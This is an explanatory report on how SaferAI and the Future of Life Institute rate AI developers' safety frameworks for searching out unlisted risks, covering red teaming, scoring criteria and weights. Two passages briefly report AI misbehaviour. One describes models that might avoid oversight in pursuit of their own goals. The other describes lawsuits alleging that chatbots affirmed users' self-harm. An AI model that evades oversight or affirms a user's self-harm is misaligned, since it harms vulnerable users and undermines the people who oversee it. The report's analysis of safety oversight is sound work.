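# How external safety ratings score AI developers' search for unlisted risks

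## What an unlisted risk is and who rates the search for one

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable AI models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company piloted the first framework that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

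Most AI developers name only a few dangers in their safety frameworks, typically biological weapons, cyberattacks and one or two others. Two outside nonprofits, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, score developers on many things, including whether they look for dangers that their frameworks leave out.

### What goes on the list

Most frameworks are based on thresholds. The developer picks a risk domain, a broad class of danger such as cyberattack or loss of control over a model. It then writes a risk model for that domain, a step-by-step account of how an AI model's capability could lead to a particular harm. It uses the risk model to set a capability threshold, the point at which an AI model would make the harm meaningfully more likely. The developer tests new models against the threshold, and any model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards.

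OpenAI's treatment of biology, which METR quotes, is typical. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it can give novices (people with a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools they had in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

A listed risk is one that the framework names and the developer tracks in this way. The lists are short, as METR's survey of December 2025 shows. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

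| Developer | Risks named in its framework, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; automated AI research |
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; autonomous AI research |
| Cohere | Malicious use (malware, child sexual exploitation); harmful outputs (illegal discrimination, insecure code) |
| G42 | Biological threats; cyberattack |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
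| Magic | Biological weapons; cyberattack; automated AI research; autonomous replication |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; advanced autonomy |
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons |
| NVIDIA | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement |
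| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |

Several of these developers have revised their frameworks since. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's study of the same twelve companies, found that nine of them monitor two to four domains. Most gave no reason for choosing those domains. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk. As the study summarises them, a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (beyond what people can already do without the model), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Neither company explains why the risks it left out fail those criteria. Cohere, a Canadian developer, does give reasons for some of its exclusions. It leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models replicating themselves, because it considers the research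 methodologically immature and often lacking a clear threat model.

The lists are probably short in large part because a risk must be measurable to be included. The rest of the framework can't be applied to a domain without a risk model, a threshold and a set of tests, and nobody can build those for a danger nobody has described. A short list therefore doesn't prove carelessness, and a developer can reasonably focus on the few harms that would be largest and hardest to reverse. But AI capabilities can also improve quickly and unpredictably, as Stelling and colleagues point out. The next severe harm could come from a domain nobody thought of in advance, and some harms would leave little chance to learn from a first mistake.

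### Two ways to be missing from it

An unlisted risk is one that the framework does not name. It may be an entire domain or a new route to harm inside a domain the developer already tracks.

Harm to users' mental health is an example of an unlisted domain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), plaintiffs have filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. No framework in the table lists this risk. The nearest entry is manipulation, which METR describes as malicious actors using a model to sway people on a large scale, for instance in an election. That description doesn't cover a chatbot that affirms one user's despair with no malicious actor involved.

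A developer may well cover self-harm in another policy, and individual deaths are not the kind of catastrophe most frameworks address. But if the framework doesn't list self-harm, it sets no threshold for that harm that could delay a release. An unlisted risk can also be well known, as this one is now that everyone in the industry has heard of the lawsuits. A search for unlisted risks would have been most useful before the first lawsuit.

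Whether a domain is unlisted depends on the document and its date. Google DeepMind's framework did not list harmful manipulation at first. The company later added it, which the Future of Life Institute counts as progress.

An unlisted route to a listed harm is harder to spot, because the harm is already on the list. Suppose a developer lists cyberattack, and its risk model describes one attacker using one AI model to break into a company's network from start to finish. In a test, a single copy of the model fails at that job, so the model stays below the threshold. Now suppose twenty copies working together can divide up the job, each doing a step it can manage alone. No one wrote down this route, and a test of a single copy could not have revealed it. Cyberattack would still look covered to a manager checking the framework.

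When an unlisted risk falls in a new domain, the developer has to decide whether to list it and, if so, build a risk model, threshold and tests from scratch. If the risk is a new route to a harm already listed, the developer has to correct its existing risk model and perhaps lower its threshold.

### Testing for a named danger and looking for an unnamed one

Most safety testing targets a danger chosen in advance. Anthropic's biological tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as METR describes them, included trials of how much the model helped novices, measurements of how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and a set of biology questions called LAB-Bench. The evaluators had biological weapons in mind before they began each of these tests. Such tests can be rigorous, and the developer can compare their results with a threshold, but they give no information about dangers the evaluators did not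 have in mind.

In open-ended red teaming, experts probe a model for risks that nobody specified in advance. There is no threshold to compare the results with. If the experts find something, such as an ability the developer did not expect, someone then has to work out whether and how it could lead to harm. The search also has no natural end. If a team finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the team may have had too little time or the wrong experts.

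The name can be confusing because "red teaming" on its own usually means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, often with a specific harm in mind. Experts trying to make a model give weapons instructions despite its safeguards are red teaming, but they are not looking for an unlisted risk. A developer that promises red teaming has therefore not necessarily promised an open-ended search.

METR separates the two activities in the sample frameworks it has drafted for developers to adapt. One has a separate section on exploratory evaluation and open-ended red teaming, followed by the integration of findings. In another (METR, 2025), developers add open-ended testing to their evaluations "to discover unexpected behaviors and properties".

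### The duties behind frameworks

Frameworks began as voluntary documents. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have signed since. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not published a framework, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

Two legal regimes now rely on the same documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, comply with it and "clearly and conspicuously publish" it on their websites. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation under the law. In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic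 risk", roughly the large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Providers can show that they meet those duties by signing a code of practice, under which they send their full framework to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where that is necessary for managing the risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is optional. The duties themselves are mandatory and took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

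The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) specifies four risks that every signatory must address: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Measure 2.1 also requires signatories to compile a wider list of possible systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendices, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, give public mental health as one example and "colluding" with other AI systems as one possible source of risk. Measure 3.2 adds open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours, but as part of analysing a risk the signatory has already identified, so it is better suited to finding new routes to a known risk than new kinds of risk.

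A framework's wording matters under these regimes because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. A developer that never promised to search for unlisted risks can't be fined on that basis for not searching. Someone has to read the framework and point out that the promise is missing, and regulators are only one possible audience. Stelling and colleagues argue that public scores also help investors and businesses that build on a developer's models, and that companies often respond when their reputation affects hiring or dealings with regulators. They also argue that comparing developers helps, because once one has committed to a measure, its rivals find it harder to call that measure impractical.

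### The two raters

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. When it released its first ratings in October 2024, its founder, Siméon Campos, told *TIME* that they were meant to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk (Chow, 2024). In another round in July 2025, SaferAI applied 65 criteria to the companies' frameworks, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The study by Stelling and colleagues gives the full method and results for the twelve companies in the table above, all of which had kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework.

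SaferAI took part in the work on the EU code, according to the funding platform Manifund's description of a grant to the organisation. It also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that SaferAI then scored. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and it is relevant when comparing G42 with the other companies.

The Future of Life Institute is more prominent in public debate. It describes itself as an independent nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from transformative technologies, and it both conducts research and runs public campaigns on AI. Its *AI Safety Index* comes out twice a year. The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies. The fourth, published in July 2026 and still the newest at the start of December 2026, covers nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral.

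The Index is much broader than SaferAI's ratings. A panel of seven experts grades each company in six areas. Safety frameworks are one area, and the others range from current harms to whistleblowing and preparation for existential risk. The Index also uses a wider range of evidence, including research papers, the reports that companies publish with their models and the companies' own answers to a survey. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in both SaferAI's study and the latest Index. SaferAI can't score the other four companies in the Index because they have published no full framework.

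The Index borrows SaferAI's structure for its area on safety frameworks. The area's four indicators are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment and risk governance, the same four dimensions under which SaferAI groups its 65 criteria. In the evidence sheet on risk identification that the Future of Life Institute (2025) prepared for its reviewers, one heading has the same title and number as SaferAI's criterion 1.1, "Classification of Applicable Known Risks". The Index reviewers reach their own grades, but they use SaferAI's categories. Agreement between the two raters in this area is therefore weaker confirmation than if each had decided separately what to look for.

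## What SaferAI asks a developer to show

SaferAI took its 65 criteria from a paper written mostly by its own staff, with its founder as lead author. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set out how an AI developer could use the risk management methods of aviation and nuclear power. They had found that developers' safety frameworks rarely drew on those methods and so lacked any systematic way to identify risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a later review, similarly concludes that safety practices at the frontier often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

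### What the paper borrows and what it adds

Campos and colleagues mainly borrow risk modelling from nuclear and aviation engineers, who combine two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a failed pump, and traces what could happen next. A fault tree starts with a disaster and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. The engineers then estimate how likely each path is. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to similarly break down harms into measurable steps, such as a language model helping a criminal group find software vulnerabilities.

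Neither tree can include an event that nobody thought of. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries filled many of these gaps by learning from accidents, which may not be an option for the worst AI harms. So the paper adds open-ended red teaming. It cites no precedent from aviation or nuclear power for this part, and recommends starting from the report that OpenAI published with its GPT-4o model. SaferAI presents its criteria as adaptations of practice in older high-risk industries, a description that fits risk modelling much better than the search for unknown risks.

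The paper's example of a discovery is long context, the ability of newer models to take in very large amounts of text at once. Suppose a developer's biology risk model assumes that an AI model can help with a pathogen only if it learned the relevant facts in training. With a long context, the AI model can also learn them from scientific papers that a user pastes in. The danger was already known, but the risk model doesn't cover this way it could come about, so the developer has to revise the risk model and assess the risk again.

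Such a finding can also change which safeguards make sense. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes filtering hazardous biological and chemical data out of the training set, but this doesn't affect documents that users supply. The draft also allows for identity checks on users if the material in their prompts could substantially increase the model's capabilities in these fields.

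Campos and colleagues want both the developer's staff and outsiders to do this red teaming. The testers need the right expertise, a systematic method for exploring the model, and enough resources, time and access. The developer should also promise not to interfere with or suppress outsiders' findings. When a finding looks serious, the developer reviews it in stages. Early on, the reviewers might draw a fishbone diagram, which sorts the possible causes of an event into groups. If the finding holds up, they examine it more thoroughly and eventually build a full risk model.

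A developer can model known risks before the final training run, when, as the authors note, there is less commercial pressure to cut corners to meet a release date. But open-ended red teaming requires a model to probe, so it happens during training and just before release, when delay is likely to harm the developer most.

### The search before release

SaferAI turned these recommendations into criterion 1.2, on unknown risks. Criterion 1.2.1 covers a search by the developer's staff, and 1.2.2 covers a search by third parties. Stelling and colleagues publish a checklist for each, and both list the same three items.

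1. The developer commits to a process "dedicated to identifying unknown risks that could arise from the model", and runs it before release.
2. The developer describes the resources, time and model access that the red team gets, and justifies why these are adequate.
3. The developer describes the expertise needed to identify hazards properly, and explains why its team has it.

The search can be for either new risk domains or new routes to harm within a listed domain, so a developer that looked only for new ways to carry out a cyberattack could still meet the first item.

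The word "dedicated" matters more, as Amazon's score shows. Amazon's framework says a "strong network" of internal and external red teamers is critical in "surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". SaferAI gave this passage only minimal credit in both halves of the criterion. It accepted that Amazon knows red teamers can make unexpected discoveries, but found no commitment to a process meant to find new risks. That seems fair, because Amazon says its experts specialise in risks related to "critical capabilities", its term for the dangers already on its list.

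The version of the model that testers receive affects what they can find. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that an early version without safety mitigations can help testers assess new risks from increased capabilities. Testers who get only the finished product may spend much of their time being refused and never learn what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

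A developer will find it harder to explain why its resources are enough. SaferAI's checklist sets no minimum number of people or hours. The developer could report how quickly its testers stopped discovering anything new in earlier searches. It could also train a model to have an unusual ability and see whether the testers find it without being told. Either method would give outsiders evidence to check, though it wouldn't prove that the testers had found everything.

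The expertise item is hard to apply because nobody can say which specialist will recognise a danger that nobody has described. OpenAI usually models threats first, sets priorities for testing, and chooses red teamers to match. Outside testers may then refine or widen the focus. This works well for expected dangers, but it may leave the team with the fewest specialists where the developer expects the least trouble. The qualifications in METR's draft have a similar limit. Each evaluation team needs someone with, for example, relevant research experience or three years' work in a field related to the risk under study, so the team must already know which risk it is studying. For an open-ended search, a developer could instead point to the range of fields its team covers and to its members' record of finding things that others missed.

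Campos and colleagues want outsiders involved because they may notice risks that staff have overlooked. But criterion 1.2.2 does not require the outsiders to be independent, so a contractor that relied on the developer for most of its income could apparently satisfy it. Several of SaferAI's other criteria, including the one on outside checks of security measures, do require a guarantee of independence.

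The checklists also leave out the systematic method that Campos and colleagues call for. SaferAI still seems to expect one, since it advises both Amazon and Anthropic to describe their methodology.

### What should happen to a finding

SaferAI's criterion 1.3.2.2 requires a developer to do further risk modelling and scenario analysis when it finds new risks or new routes to harm, whether through open-ended red teaming or any other evaluation. The developer may have to update several of its risk models, or all of them.

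SaferAI's example is evidence of instrumental reasoning, in which a model pursues an intermediate goal, such as avoiding oversight, because it would help achieve another goal. Many risk models assume that a human attacker directs the AI model. If the model might act on goals of its own, the developer has to reconsider that assumption in every risk model that uses it, including those for cyberattacks and AI research.

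SaferAI gave Amazon's passage about its red teamers no credit here. Amazon says that their insights help it to "identify and implement appropriate mitigations", but the passage doesn't mention updating its risk model. If testers discovered the cyberattack divided among twenty copies of a model, Amazon could keep its promise by blocking the prompts they used, even if its risk model still covered only a single copy. The next round of tests would then overlook attacks that use several copies.

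The two post-release criteria repeat this pattern for models already in use. Under 3.2.4.1, a developer needs a structured process for identifying new risk domains, or new risk models within known domains, and must justify why the process will find them. Under 3.2.4.2, the developer must do further risk modelling in response to whatever it finds through monitoring after release. SaferAI doesn't ask about staffing, expertise or outside searchers at this stage.

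These criteria go somewhat beyond the paper. For the period after release, Campos and colleagues mainly advise monitoring indicators for risks the developer has already identified, while watching for incidents and for new techniques that make a released model more capable. Counting attempts to get weapons instructions out of a model, for instance, would help to monitor a listed risk but would not reveal a new one. One method in METR's draft, tracking new patterns of use in public forums and on social media, comes closer to what SaferAI wants.

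Campos and colleagues expect staff at AI companies to come across some new risks by chance, which is partly why they recommend channels for reporting problems anonymously. SaferAI scores those channels separately, under governance.

### Explaining why a known risk is missing

Criterion 1.1.2 is easy to confuse with the search for unknown risks, because both concern what a framework leaves out. But 1.1.2 is about risks that researchers have already described. SaferAI's list of these has four entries: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and loss of control through autonomous AI research. A developer can meet the criterion by covering all four and breaking loss of control down further. Otherwise it must give strong justification for each omission, using at least one of three kinds of support:

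- academic literature or scientific consensus
- its own threat modelling, if it is open about it
- validation by named outside experts, with their reasons

A developer earns further credit by saying which other risks it might monitor in future and exactly what would put them on the list.

This is more lenient than the original paper. Campos and colleagues would let a developer exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, which would make that condition hard to meet.

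The two criteria can give different results for the same company. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it was "not yet sufficiently understood". SaferAI gave Anthropic partial credit under 1.1.2 for explaining why it left risks out, but objected that poor understanding is a reason to study a risk more, not to set it aside. It gave Anthropic no credit under 1.2 because it found no procedure for discovering new risks before release.

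That second judgement is debatable. In the same policy, Anthropic promised to make a "compelling case" that it was not overlooking any threat model that posed substantial risk, which would be hard to do without searching for missing ones. SaferAI did credit this promise, but under risk modelling. The promise also applied to each capability threshold, so it covered routes to listed harms rather than new domains, and Anthropic didn't say who would search or how. SaferAI's decision is defensible given the checklist's wording, though a more generous scorer might have given a little credit for the implied search.

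### The finer version of July 2025

A scoring sheet that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025 contains an earlier and more detailed version of the unknown-risks criterion. It has five sub-criteria where the current version has two checklists:

| Search | Sub-criterion in July 2025 | Where it is now |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Adequate methodology, including resources, time and access | 1.2.1, without the word "methodology" |
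| Internal | Appropriate expertise | 1.2.1 |
| Third-party | Appropriate expertise | 1.2.2 |
| Third-party | Adequate resources, time and access | 1.2.2 |
| Third-party | Commitment to non-interference with findings | 3.2.3.2, in a narrower form |

The old layout showed more clearly what a company had earned credit for. OpenAI, for instance, got a little credit for its internal team's expertise and none for its methodology. The current version combines these in a single score, with the reasoning in a note. However, the new checklists begin with an explicit commitment to search before release, which the sheet does not list as a separate requirement.

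The change to non-interference is more significant. In July 2025 it made up about a third of the third-party half. It is now part of a criterion on the transparency of evaluation results, which requires a developer to let outsiders write their own reports on their evaluations. Stelling and colleagues define evaluations as assessments of the developer's key risk indicators and key control indicators, which measure how dangerous a model is and how well the safeguards work. An outside team that found a new kind of danger would not be assessing either. Read literally, the current criteria therefore don't penalise a developer for keeping the right to suppress reports of new dangers, which are what an open-ended search is meant to find. SaferAI may not have intended this, and a scorer might well read the definition more broadly.

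A developer could close the gap in its own framework. METR's draft includes a promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators for their findings or publications if they follow certain rules. It also normally limits publication delays to 30 business days.

### A clause that would earn high marks

A commitment to search for unlisted risks is not enough to satisfy the checklists. In the section on open-ended red teaming in METR's earlier sample framework, the developer commits to involving experts and lay people from civil society, academia, security research and affected communities. They will look for new attack methods, unexpected failures and emergent behaviours, and the developer will incorporate the results into its risk assessments. But the section doesn't say whether the search will happen before release, how long it will last, or why these people are the right ones.

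The clause below is an illustration, written for an imaginary developer. All its details are invented.

> (1) Before we release a frontier model, an internal team will search it for risks that this framework does not name, including new routes to the harms it does name. (2) Eight people will search full time for six weeks, with access to the model's full reasoning and to versions with and without safeguards. (3) In our last three searches the team found nothing serious after the fourth week, so we consider six weeks enough, but we will extend any search that is still producing serious findings at the end. (4) The work requires skill in drawing out hidden abilities and knowledge of many fields where those abilities could do harm. (5) Four of the team have published discoveries of unexpected model behaviour, and the others have worked in medicine, banking, power supply and child protection.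 (6) Before release, an outside organisation will run its own search for unnamed risks with six staff, four weeks and the same access, which it has told us in writing is enough for its methods. (7) We will appoint only an organisation that has found serious risks a developer had missed, as our current partner did with two earlier models. (8) The organisation will write its own report, and we will not edit or suppress it. (9) If either team finds anything serious, we will revise every risk model it affects, or build a new one, before we decide on release. (10) After release, a monitoring team will review user reports, incidents and outside research every month for further unnamed risks, because millions of users will try things that our testers did not. (11) If that team finds anything serious, we will revise our risk models.

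| Criterion | What SaferAI looks for | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.1 | Commitment to a dedicated internal search before release | 1 |
| 1.2.1 | Resources, time and access, with reasons | 2, 3 |
| 1.2.1 | Expertise, with reasons | 4, 5 |
| 1.2.2 | Commitment to a dedicated outside search before release | 6 |
| 1.2.2 | Resources, time and access, with reasons | 6 |
| 1.2.2 | Expertise, with reasons | 7 |
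| 1.3.2.2 | Red-team findings trigger further risk modelling | 9 |
| 3.2.4.1 | Structured search after release, with reasons | 10 |
| 3.2.4.2 | Findings after release trigger further risk modelling | 11 |

Sentence 8 would have counted towards the third-party search in July 2025. It now helps only with criterion 3.2.3.2, and only if the scorer treats the outside search as an evaluation under that criterion. Nothing in the clause would help with criterion 1.1.2, because it doesn't explain why the framework leaves out any particular known risk.

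Most of the clause would be easy to write. A developer could adopt sentences 1, 9 and 11 immediately, but sentences 3, 5 and 7 depend on past searches, an existing team and a partner with a track record. A developer that had never looked for unlisted risks could promise to start, but it would need other reasons to think its search was good enough.

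## How SaferAI turns a framework's text into a score

SaferAI's researchers read a developer's framework, compare it with the checklist for each of the 65 criteria, and give each criterion a mark from 0 to 100%. They then combine the marks in a weighted average. The credit a developer can get for searching for unlisted risks depends on what the researchers accept as evidence, how they mark it and how much weight they give the search.

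### Only the framework counts

SaferAI bases its scores on the framework alone. It doesn't count research papers or system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. If a company has two frameworks, SaferAI scores only one. Anthropic published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored its Responsible Scaling Policy because they considered it more comprehensive.

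Stelling and colleagues illustrate the rule with Anthropic, which published research in 2022 describing its open-ended red teaming. The research earns no credit under SaferAI's criteria unless Anthropic's framework also mentions the practice. They point out that the research may describe an experiment that Anthropic later dropped, and that outsiders have no way to tell.

SaferAI based its first ratings, in October 2024, on everything that companies had made public. It graded six companies from 0 to 5 on how well they identified risks, set limits on acceptable risk, and reduced it. According to SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a grade above 4 meant strong risk management. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that Anthropic got the highest grade, 2.2. xAI got 0 because it had published almost nothing about risk management.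 SaferAI rated Mistral "very weak", but under the current rule it couldn't have graded Mistral because the company had not published a framework.

Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for narrowing the evidence:

- A framework is a formal commitment to a continuing practice, while a system card or research paper may only record what a developer did once.
- Some developers publish far more than others, so counting everything could favour the larger companies.
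- System cards vary in depth, even between models from the same developer, which makes it hard to score them consistently.

The point about commitment is the most persuasive, because a developer can stop doing what it described in a research paper without breaking a promise, but California can now fine it for violating its framework. The worry about volume is weaker, since a developer that publishes more about its searches may be doing more of them.

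Uneven system cards are a real problem for a scorer, but a scorer who ignores them may miss details that matter for SaferAI's checklists. The checklists cover how much time, access and expertise the red team has. These details can change with every model, so a system card is a natural place for them. A framework covers many models, and a developer may not want to include numbers that will soon have to change.

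The rule also affects how companies rank. SaferAI gives Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers evidence from outside the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework has more of these on risk modelling and monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more optional wording.

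Google DeepMind complained after the July 2025 ratings that SaferAI had not taken all of the company's safety efforts into account. SaferAI had left some out deliberately. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's score was twice Meta's in October 2024, and that Meta had since overtaken it. Between the two rounds, Meta published a framework and SaferAI stopped counting documents other than frameworks, so we can't tell from the scores how much either company's practice changed.

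### From words to marks

SaferAI uses the same seven marks for every criterion. The right-hand column below, which is not part of SaferAI's method, illustrates roughly what a developer might write about an internal search before release to earn each mark.

| Mark | What it means | What a developer might write |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No mention | Nothing about risks outside its list |
| 10% | A minimal reference with almost no detail | Red teamers sometimes notice things we did not expect |
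| 25% | Partly addressed, with sparse detail | We will search for new risks before release |
| 50% | Decent information and a structured approach, but important gaps | The same promise, with the team's size and access, but no reasons why these are enough |
| 75% | Substantial detail and only minor gaps | Good reasons for the team's size and access, but little on its expertise |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases | Everything on the checklist, and what happens if the search is still producing findings at the deadline |
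| 100% | Exemplary in depth, rigour and foresight | The same, with evidence from earlier searches that the method works |

The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because, as Stelling and colleagues explain, telling a missing commitment from a barely present one takes more precision than separating two middling ones. For unknown risks, only the distinction between missing and barely present has mattered so far, because no developer has scored above 10%.

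SaferAI does not say how many items on its unknown-risks checklists a developer must satisfy for each mark, so two careful scorers could give the clauses in the table different marks. It does set such a rule for a few other criteria. For example, a developer can't get more than 50% if it has a process for gathering proof that its security measures work but gives no proof.

The definitions of the marks also refer to how complete a developer's "implementation" appears to be, which is strange because scorers see only the framework. In practice, they can judge how fully a developer has described its search, and perhaps infer from the detail that the search exists.

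A developer scores lower for saying it "may" do something than for saying it "will". NVIDIA, for instance, says it may test for "emerging risks", and gets 10% for its internal search. OpenAI and G42 both describe outside checks on their safeguards against misuse but leave themselves free to skip those checks, and each gets 25% for that criterion. Stelling and colleagues reason that a framework should let staff, regulators and the public examine a developer's plans before a danger appears, which isn't possible if the developer hasn't decided what it will do. On some criteria, SaferAI also gives credit for outside audits, which can hold a developer to account even without a firm public promise.

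This part of the scoring conflicts with a developer's legal interests. A developer that firmly promises to search for unlisted risks could be fined for skipping the search, but one that says only that it "may" search probably wouldn't be. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can create liability, but respond that frameworks are supposed to provide that kind of accountability. A company's lawyers may well still prefer the optional wording, which lowers the score by only a few points.

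### Who checks the marks

One SaferAI researcher scored the criteria on risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored those on governance. Two more then reviewed every score to check that the reasoning was sound and the companies had been treated alike. The team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. When a company revised its framework during the study, the team rescored the affected criteria and rechecked the other companies.

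The team reviewed more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words about them. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, SaferAI publishes the mark, the passages it relied on, its reasoning and its advice for improvement. This is the best safeguard in the process, because anyone who doubts a mark can check the passage themselves. The internal review is less reassuring, because the reviewers checked marks that a colleague had already given, which makes it easier to agree than if each had marked the frameworks separately.

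Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the marks involve judgement. The line between "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed" is not always clear, and reasonable people could disagree about whether an ambiguous passage satisfies a checklist. Small differences in the totals therefore mean little. The study gives Anthropic's overall score as 34% in its main results and 35% in an appendix.

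SaferAI acknowledges that it checks whether a developer describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A developer could earn a high mark for capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for outside audits by auditors who lack expertise. To judge quality, SaferAI would need internal documents and data on how well the measures work.

The unknown-risks checklists partly address this by requiring developers to justify their resources and expertise. A developer that assigned two people for an afternoon would struggle to defend that in writing. But a developer could give good reasons for a six-week search that then missed an obvious danger, and its score would stay the same because SaferAI has no criterion for whether a search has ever found anything.

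### What the search is worth

The overall score is the average of four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Within risk identification, known risks count for 40%, unknown risks for 20% and risk modelling for 40%. The unknown-risks criterion therefore makes up 5% of the overall score (25% × 20%). Within that criterion, the internal search counts for 70% and the search by third parties for 30%.

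OpenAI has the highest score for risk identification. It gets 63% for known risks, 0% for unknown risks and 18% for risk modelling:

0.4 × 63 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18 = 32.4

SaferAI reports this as 32%. If OpenAI had full marks for unknown risks, the calculation would be:

0.4 × 63 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 18 = 52.4

OpenAI's score for risk identification would rise by 20 points, to about 52%. Risk identification makes up a quarter of the overall score, which would therefore rise by 5 points, from 33% to 38%.

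The two post-release criteria count for much less. Continuous monitoring makes up half of risk treatment, and monitoring for novel risks is a tenth of that half. The two criteria split this share equally, and together they make up 1.25% of the overall score. OpenAI scores 10% on each. Full marks on both would raise its risk treatment score from 38% to about 42.5%, and its overall score by 1.1 points.

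The table adds criterion 1.3.2.2, which requires further risk modelling when red teamers or other evaluators find a new risk.

| Criterion | Calculation | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.1 Internal search before release | 25% × 20% × 70% | 3.5% |
| 1.2.2 Third-party search before release | 25% × 20% × 30% | 1.5% |
| 1.3.2.2 Using findings in risk models | 25% × 40% × 40% × 15% | 0.6% |
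| 3.2.4.1 Search after release | 25% × 50% × 10% × 50% | 0.625% |
| 3.2.4.2 Using findings after release | 25% × 50% × 10% × 50% | 0.625% |
| Total | | 6.85% |

The imaginary developer's clause in the previous section could thus earn just under 7 points out of 100, most of them for searching before release and very few for acting on the results. If the developer deleted its promise to revise its risk models after a pre-release finding, it would lose 0.6 points and keep the 5 it earned for the search. That seems the wrong way round, since a search is of little use if nobody acts on what it finds.

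The promise to let outsiders report freely counts for less since SaferAI moved it out of the unknown-risks criterion. In July 2025 it made up about 0.5% of the overall score, according to the scoring sheet the Future of Life Institute published. The current, narrower version makes up about 0.2%.

SaferAI also, oddly, doesn't let an outside search replace an internal one, though it allows this kind of substitution elsewhere. For example, it can use the mark for a strong outside check on a developer's security measures in place of the marks for the developer's own description and proof. But a developer that handed its whole search for unlisted risks to an excellent outside team could get at most 30% for unknown risks, while one that searched only with its own staff could get 70%. Staff searches may deserve more weight because staff usually have more time with the model and better access to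 it, but outsiders may see what staff have missed.

### What the weight implies

Stelling and colleagues explain the weights only as their assessment of how important each criterion is for effective risk management. They don't explain why unknown risks count for a fifth of risk identification, or why the internal search counts for more than twice as much as the outside one.

SaferAI has also changed its view of what matters most. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, it called risk tolerance and analysis the most important part of its method, but the corresponding dimension now has the same weight as the other three. Governance now makes up a quarter of the total score, though SaferAI left it out of the first ratings, partly because good governance improves everything else a company does, so scoring it separately might count the same strengths twice.

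The internal search makes up 3.5% of SaferAI's total score, more than twice the roughly 1.5% that each of the 65 criteria would have if they were weighted equally. Only three other criteria with a fixed weight count for more. Unknown risks as a whole make up 5%, the same as oversight by the board and other governing bodies. The search has little influence on the total mainly because SaferAI scores so many other things.

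Anthropic has the highest overall score, 34%, despite scoring 0% for unknown risks, because averaging lets a developer offset a weakness in one area with strengths in others. Anthropic gets high marks for protecting staff who report violations of its policy and for sharing its test results. It deserves credit for both, but neither makes up for a danger that nobody has found. Stelling and colleagues themselves describe identifying risks as a foundation for the rest of risk management.

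SaferAI could deal with this by capping the overall score of any developer that does badly on unknown risks. But the cap would currently apply to all twelve companies. A cap low enough to matter would hide differences in how well they manage the risks they do list, and the listed risks may well be the larger danger.

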